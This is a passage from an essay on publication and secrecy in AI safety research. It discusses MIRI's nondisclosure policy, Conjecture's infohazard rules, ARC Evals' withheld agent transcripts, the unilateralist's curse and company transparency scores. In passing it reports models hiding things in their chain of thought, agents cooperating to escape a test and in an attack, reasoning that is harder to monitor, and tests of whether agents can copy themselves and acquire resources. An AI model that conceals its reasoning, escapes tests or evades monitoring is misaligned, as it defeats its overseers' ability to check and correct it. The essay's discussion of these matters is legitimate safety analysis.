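The last three years provide some support for Christiano's view that later time is worth more. In 2023, nobody could have studied how a leading model hides things in a long chain of thought, because leading models didn't write them yet. Nobody could have examined 1,200 agents cooperating to escape a test, either. Dario Amodei argues that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. As Gan notes, this is a reason for optimism but not a numerical estimate, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

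AI systems that do research could raise v a great deal. Christiano expected this, but he thought the gain would cancel out because the same systems would also speed up capabilities research, making lost time harder to get back. If AI makes both kinds of research twice as fast, v might rise from 2 to 4 while c falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so cv would still be 1. The effects don't cancel if AI speeds up one kind of research more than the other. If it doubled the speed of safety research but quadrupled that of capabilities research, v would still be 4 but c would fall to 0.125, making the net value −0.5. This could happen because developers can usually test their ideas more easily than safety researchers can.

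*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* questions the common claim that most useful safety work will happen at "crunch time", just before AGI. Suppose people produce 10 units of safety research early on. If AI systems later add 1,000 units, the early work hardly matters. But if they multiply the early work by 100, doubling it to 20 units raises the total from 1,000 to 2,000. AI systems may need people to choose good questions and recognise wrong answers, in which case early human work would keep much of its value.

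Several prominent groups now want to slow AI development to gain time. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In August, the project suggested capping the existential risk each company may create, for example at 1 per cent a month. Amodei argued in September that slower progress could give researchers another year or two for alignment, interpretability and testing.

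Such limits would change the downside of sharing an insight. If a rule fixed the dates at which companies could reach each level of capability, they couldn't use a faster method until the rule ended, although a rival not subject to the rule could use it immediately. If a rule instead capped risk, better safeguards would let a company develop faster while staying under the cap, so even a result useful only for safety would speed up development.

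Without any such limit, the harm an insight does by speeding up progress depends on how much work remains after it. Christiano defended measurements and small improvements to agents when he expected much of the work on AI was still to come. A researcher who predicts the design of the first AGI may have one of the last ideas needed to build it. If developers could finish the system within a month of reading her description, slower progress later would offset almost none of the time they saved.

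## What research groups have withheld, and what it did to their thinking

A researcher who fears that publishing her description of AGI would give developers one of the last ideas they need can still discuss it with colleagues who agree to keep it private. In 2018 MIRI adopted a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default", under which most results would stay inside the group unless somebody decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

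### Closed rooms

Nate Soares, MIRI's director at the time, believed that fear of spreading dangerous ideas was stopping his colleagues from having ideas. He and others had noticed themselves flinching from an insight when they hadn't yet worked out what a developer might do with it, and they usually hadn't. A researcher who looks only for ideas that are safe to share with everyone has to skip every idea that is only probably safe. Soares suspected that the skipped ideas might include most of the deep ones MIRI wanted.

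The policy let researchers tell colleagues about an idea first and worry about its dangers only when somebody proposed publishing it. MIRI had already tried this at retreats and in rooms where everyone knew that nothing said would be shared outside. Researchers reported that they thought more freely there and got further in their brainstorming.

Some of MIRI's other reasons had little to do with danger. Soares thought explaining MIRI's ideas to outsiders would take a lot of time and benefit them little, because the ideas were still at the stage of Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electricity and magnetism. Faraday recorded his discoveries in hundreds of pages, and James Clerk Maxwell later expressed them in a few equations. Soares also wanted researchers to stop thinking about how their work would look to other people.

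He admitted that the policy would have serious drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and to judge candidates by working with them before hiring them. It would get less criticism from visitors, and donors would give less because they couldn't see what they were paying for. It would also do less to help researchers elsewhere. He still expected the research to go significantly faster overall.

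Two years later, MIRI's main secret project had "largely failed", according to its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). Neither Soares nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main work. Soares didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. They also felt they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the project or moved on to different experiments.

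In 2023 MIRI turned to policy and public communication. It no longer expected alignment researchers to finish in time, and the public and officials had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, so it had to explain its reasoning to as many people as possible. It also continued to do some research.

### What secrecy can be blamed for

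There is little evidence that secrecy caused the failure. It isn't among Soares's three explanations, and MIRI thought that alignment research elsewhere, much of it public, was doing no better. Publishing might have saved time if a critic had found a flaw in the theory in 2018, but MIRI's earlier public papers hadn't brought it much useful criticism. Soares kept meeting people who had read them and badly misunderstood what MIRI was trying to do.

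The harm from secrecy is easier to see once a project has failed. Other researchers can learn from the failure if they know what the project's members tried, but MIRI had kept the technical details private. Another group with the same idea might therefore have to repeat the work to find out where it goes wrong.

While the project lasted, outsiders also couldn't judge its progress from the work itself. One forum commenter pointed out that a group may publish nothing because its results are too dangerous, because it has no results, or because its members enjoy believing they have exciting secrets. At the end of 2019, MIRI reported "steady progress" but also disappointment at its concrete results, and a year later it gave up on the project.

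The loss of donors that Soares feared was not severe. In 2020, MIRI had received about $6.4 million by December, more than two thirds of it from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and it expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million. A group can evidently fund secret research if one large donor trusts it, but a new group without MIRI's reputation might not find such a donor.

MIRI's claim that people think better in closed rooms is plausible, but it relies on the researchers' self-reports, and MIRI reported no comparison with similar open rooms. Retreats also differ from ordinary work in other ways, and MIRI later wrote that small research retreats presumably get much of their energy from being new and short. In 2020 many of its staff lived together in the countryside during the pandemic and again reported that research felt faster, this time crediting the quiet and the company of other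 researchers. They also said that they changed direction more often, and their biggest change was to drop the secret project.

### Keeping quiet alone

Herd also kept ideas to himself, but he had no group to share them with in confidence. From 1999 to 2022 he worked in a laboratory that modelled how the brain produces thought, where he developed a theory of how a brain that does most things in parallel thinks one thought after another. In his theory, the neurons that represent a thought fatigue as they fire, which lets other neurons fire, and the pattern of the last thought determines which ones do. At first he thought the theory was too vague to publish. Later he decided not to publish it in case it brought AGI closer, although he did publish related work on how the brain selects its next thought.

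He now believes that the theory would not have sped anything up, because language models have overtaken designs based on the brain. If so, his silence on this subject protected nobody. It probably did little harm either, since his laboratory's funding didn't fit the theory and he might not have published it anyway.

Herd's silence about language-model agents hurt his thinking more. He had avoided discussing how to turn language models into agents because he considered the subject an information hazard, and he suspected that many others had done the same. Once AutoGPT and similar programs appeared, there was little left to keep secret. In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023), he wrote that because he hadn't discussed such agents, he had failed to think through what they would mean for AI progress and alignment. He published the essay as a late attempt to do so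 and asked others to join him, so that alignment work could anticipate the technology instead of following it.

Gao, the researcher who thinks dangerous ideas are rare, has seen similar damage in others. He believes that fear of saying things has greatly harmed discussion of alignment, and that people do even more harm when they are afraid to think about capabilities in case they come up with something dangerous. People who avoid the whole subject also can't learn how the best capabilities researchers expect to reach AGI, which he thinks teaches alignment researchers a lot even when they disagree.

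Herd found that secrecy stopped him from thinking, while MIRI found that it helped, but both describe the same fear, which makes people censor an idea before they have examined it. MIRI reduced the fear by making it safe to talk to colleagues. Herd had no colleagues with whom he could safely discuss this subject, so when he didn't publish his ideas he couldn't discuss them either, and he found that he needed discussion in order to think.

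Leake's advice to keep ideas about AI private would therefore hurt an independent researcher much more than a member of a research group, who could follow it and still get criticism from colleagues every day. But colleagues who were chosen for agreeing about what matters are more likely to miss the same mistakes. MIRI had long hired people whose taste in research closely matched its own, though it hoped to relax this in 2018.

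### A theory that nobody may hear

Keeping a theory private also affects people who never wanted to know it, if somebody bases a public forecast on it. This happened in a written debate that MIRI hosted in 2021, in which Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed how suddenly AI might become very powerful. Yudkowsky had specific ideas about how to build AGI other than by enlarging existing models, but he didn't think he should reveal them. Ngo asked how they could proceed if Yudkowsky wouldn't explain the theory behind his view.

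One of their disagreements was about estimates of how much computing AGI would need. Open Philanthropy had recently published an estimate based partly on the human brain. Yudkowsky described a calculation of this type in which training takes 10¹³ steps of 10¹⁶ operations each, or 10²⁹ operations altogether. He considered such numbers nearly meaningless. Nobody would estimate a computer's power consumption from a brain's, he said, because people know a lot about how each uses electricity. He thought anyone who knew how AGI would work would find comparing their computing just as unhelpful, whatever the details turned out to be.

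Ngo replied that learning details had moved him in the opposite direction. He used to think the speed with which humans pulled ahead of other apes was a convincing reason to expect AI to improve suddenly. After looking into why humans had advanced so quickly, he concluded that it was partly due to the sudden growth of culture, which wouldn't happen again when developers trained an AI. If details can change a person's mind in either direction, Ngo couldn't assume that Yudkowsky's undisclosed details would support Yudkowsky's view.

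Yudkowsky described a dilemma that kept him from ever publicly using a theory about how to build more capable AI to win the debate. Stating a true theory would do the world a disservice, and an argument based on a false one would be unsound. He may have been sincere, but someone with a bad theory could say the same thing, and listeners would have no way to tell the difference.

Listeners can sometimes judge a forecaster by past forecasts instead of by reasons. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had predicted, between about 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before AGI arrived. Yudkowsky couldn't think of any notable examples, and said his view didn't imply he should be able to predict such things. They then looked for a future test, and Ngo imagined a later version of GPT that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky thought a model could do this by rearranging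 arguments from the internet, without being able to do science. Ngo said this wasn't unreasonable but made it harder to find a test on which their predictions would differ.

Ngo pointed out that it was difficult to make a neural network do better by giving it more computing power while it ran. Yudkowsky replied that people would probably invent designs that could use more computing power before they reached AGI. Since 2024, leading models have reasoned for longer about harder questions, which supports his prediction. He made it without revealing any design, so a forecaster can publish some consequences of a theory and keep the theory private. But one such success is weak evidence for the theory, since people with quite different theories could have made the same prediction.

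The dilemma also assumes that sharing any true theory of this kind does more harm than good. Only the people who know the theory can judge that, and they have already decided to keep it private. Yudkowsky could have shown his ideas to a few sceptics and let them report whether they were persuaded. That would have shown the public that someone other than the inventor had checked the theory, even though they couldn't check it themselves.

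### Telling some people but not others

Several groups have tried policies between full secrecy and open publication. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is one of the most detailed. Conjecture, an alignment company in London, expected some of its staff to discover ways to make AI more capable while working on alignment, so it labelled every project secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. Staff may discuss a private project with certain groups, such as another safety organisation, and a public project with anyone.

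A new project starts as secret if it could conceivably help capabilities. One person, the company's head Connor Leahy, knows about every secret and private project, so that somebody can see what the whole company is doing. Publishing a private project requires agreement from all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Anyone who deliberately leaks a secret, including the company's leaders, loses their job.

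Conjecture's policy covers published methods as well as new inventions. For example, staff may not let outsiders know that the company is interested in a published method for training networks faster, because this might draw attention to the method. Bostrom called this an attention hazard. But the policy applies only to information that could directly speed up AGI, and staff may not use it to hide something embarrassing.

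Conjecture limited the number of people who knew each secret because each additional person makes a leak more likely. If each person has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all 30 members of a company keep it is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent. But an idea with fewer readers also gets less criticism. If each reader independently had a 10 per cent chance (an invented number) of noticing a serious flaw in the idea, the chance that at least one of 30 readers would notice it is about 96 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single reader.

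| Number of readers | Secret survives if each is 99% reliable | Secret survives if each is 95% reliable | Somebody notices the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 10% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 41% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 65% |
| 30 | 74% | 21% | 96% |

A researcher can get a good deal of criticism at little risk if her readers are very reliable, but if they are slightly less so, she has to give up either most of the criticism or most of the secrecy. Choosing readers carefully may therefore matter more than their number. The calculation also treats every leak as equally bad, though Conjecture noted that some leaks do little harm and that people usually can't tell in advance which ones.

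Conjecture said it expected secrecy to take an emotional toll on its staff, most of whom were young immigrants who socialised mainly with colleagues and talked a lot about work. It thought that lonely or stressed employees would be more likely to let something slip. One remedy it considered was giving everyone some work that wasn't secret. It also said that 99 per cent of ideas are "brain food" and are useful only because people share them, which seems at odds with its policy of making so many projects secret by default.

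Readers of the policy noticed practical problems. One pointed out that Leahy could delay a project for months if he was too busy to answer questions about whom its members could tell. Another observed that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it, because each of them can object. Conjecture had barely begun to use the policy when it published it, so the document records what the company intended.

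ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, withheld some details when it published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The team tested whether language-model agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new difficulties. It gave the agents 12 tasks, from looking something up on Wikipedia to running a campaign of fraudulent emails, with a person supervising. The withheld material included the full transcripts of the agents' work and more detailed accounts of what they did well and badly.

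In *Managing risks of our own work*, ARC Evals says its best guess was that publishing more would have made the world safer. The team broadly agreed with Christiano, who had argued for sharing such measurements, though it was less confident and its staff disagreed among themselves. It also guessed that most people with a stake in the decision would have approved. But some reviewers of the draft had significant concerns, so the team chose to be cautious and published less. It offered to show more to safety researchers who asked, and planned to share some of the material with AI companies and policymakers.

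AutoGPT's creator said he had been inspired by a description of ARC Evals' tests in the document OpenAI published about GPT-4, so a safety evaluation helped start the wave of agents that took Herd by surprise. ARC Evals thought somebody would soon have written a similar program anyway, and noted that LangChain, another toolkit for building agents, had appeared independently before ARC Evals' work was public.

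The withheld details turned out not to be essential. In *Reproducing ARC Evals’ recent report on language model agents*, an outsider describes writing his own agent and getting results like those in the report. Other people could therefore check the findings despite the omissions, which supports the compromise. But the omissions also wouldn't have stopped a competent programmer from building such an agent. They may have protected some finer points of agent design, though nobody outside the team could tell how valuable those were.

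Anthropic has described a practice more flexible than Conjecture's rigid categories. It treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish, and weighs the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities case by case, with a formal review for difficult cases. However, outsiders can't see how the company weighs benefit against risk.

### When one optimist is enough

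Rules like these matter partly because researchers can't always rely on their own judgement. If several people have the same dangerous idea and any of them can publish it, the most optimistic of them will decide for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too much publication even if everyone is well-meaning and unbiased.

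One of their examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War. The four governments' restraint could not keep the mechanism secret once a single other group decided to publish it.

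In their model, each person estimates the value of publishing and publishes if the estimate is above zero. The estimate equals the true value plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that the true value is −1, so publishing would do harm. One person makes the mistake of publishing if their error is greater than 1, which has a probability of about 0.16. With N people who judge independently, the probability that at least one of them publishes is

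1 − (1 − 0.16)^N,

which is about 50 per cent for four people and 82 per cent for ten.

Herd's experience resembles this. He and perhaps many others kept quiet about agents, and then one programmer released AutoGPT. The fit is imperfect because the programmer may never have asked himself whether releasing it was good for the world. But the result was the same, and the people who had kept quiet had lost several years they could have used to prepare.

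Bostrom and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which any one person can stop something useful. Their example is the Norse god Baldr, who could have returned from the dead if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused. Conjecture's rule that all members of a project must agree to publish creates this problem. The model from Bostrom and colleagues can be used to compare three rules for a group of five, with the same errors and a true value of either −1 or +1.

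| Rule | A harmful paper appears | A useful paper appears |
|---|---|---|
| Any member may publish | 58% | over 99.9% |
| A majority must agree | 3% | 97% |
| All must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

A majority vote does well at both blocking harmful papers and letting useful ones through. Requiring everyone's agreement blocks nearly all harmful papers but also more than half of the useful ones. That may be the right choice if a harmful paper could cause a catastrophe and a useful one would only save a few weeks. ARC Evals believed that a majority would favour fuller publication, yet it let the worries of a few reviewers decide, which was closer to requiring everyone's agreement than to a majority vote.

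The table applies only if the five people's errors are independent. If they have the same training and read the same forums, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote will correct fewer of them. They also have to see the paper to vote on it, which can be a problem when the paper itself is dangerous.

People who can't consult each other can still correct for the curse. Each can ask what the idea is probably worth if everyone else who has it decided against publishing, and then require a higher estimate before publishing. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two people should publish only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. To make this correction, each person has to guess how many others have had the idea. The researcher with an AGI design made of existing techniques might reasonably guess that many have,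 which ought to make her more cautious. But if she is right, one of them will probably publish soon whatever she does, so her caution achieves less.

### What companies disclose now

Companies have the most unpublished knowledge about AI, and they have commercial reasons to keep it secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they publish each of 100 kinds of information. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The best-known American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were in the middle.

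Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, since Wan and colleagues revised many of the questions and scored some companies for the first time. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it used 6 × 10²³ operations to train its model, but gave no figure in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing they used for training, and how people use their models after release. They disclosed much more about what their models can do and the risks those models pose. This slightly resembles Christiano's recommendation to share measurements of capability and keep new methods private. But Wan and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how much each company prioritizes transparency, and they don't suggest that companies withhold information to protect the world from faster progress.

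Outsiders also can't rely on many of the measurements. Companies often left out the details needed to repeat a test, and only some let independent evaluators examine a model before release. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, and such overlap can inflate a model's scores.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't solve this. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let people download their models, but the companies averaged only 30 points because they said so little about how they made and tested the models.

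Disclosure in 2026 was similarly uneven. OpenAI published detailed measurements showing that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, but it didn't confirm whether a new architecture was involved. Outside researchers could therefore learn that a safeguard had weakened, but not enough to say whether it would weaken further. METR described in detail how OpenAI's agents had cooperated in the July attack, although in 2023 it had removed detailed accounts of the strengths and weaknesses of agents it had built itself. In 2026, however, OpenAI already knew more about the agents than METR did.

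Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, came to favor openness in 2025. He argued that a company developing AGI in secret would endanger everyone, because only a few of its staff could look for mistakes in its safety plans, and its leaders would gain great power before the public knew there was anything to object to.

His argument is strongest for a company that already has a powerful system, since outsiders would mainly learn about a danger that already exists. It is weaker for a researcher who has only an idea, because she can't tell the public without also telling the companies that might build it.
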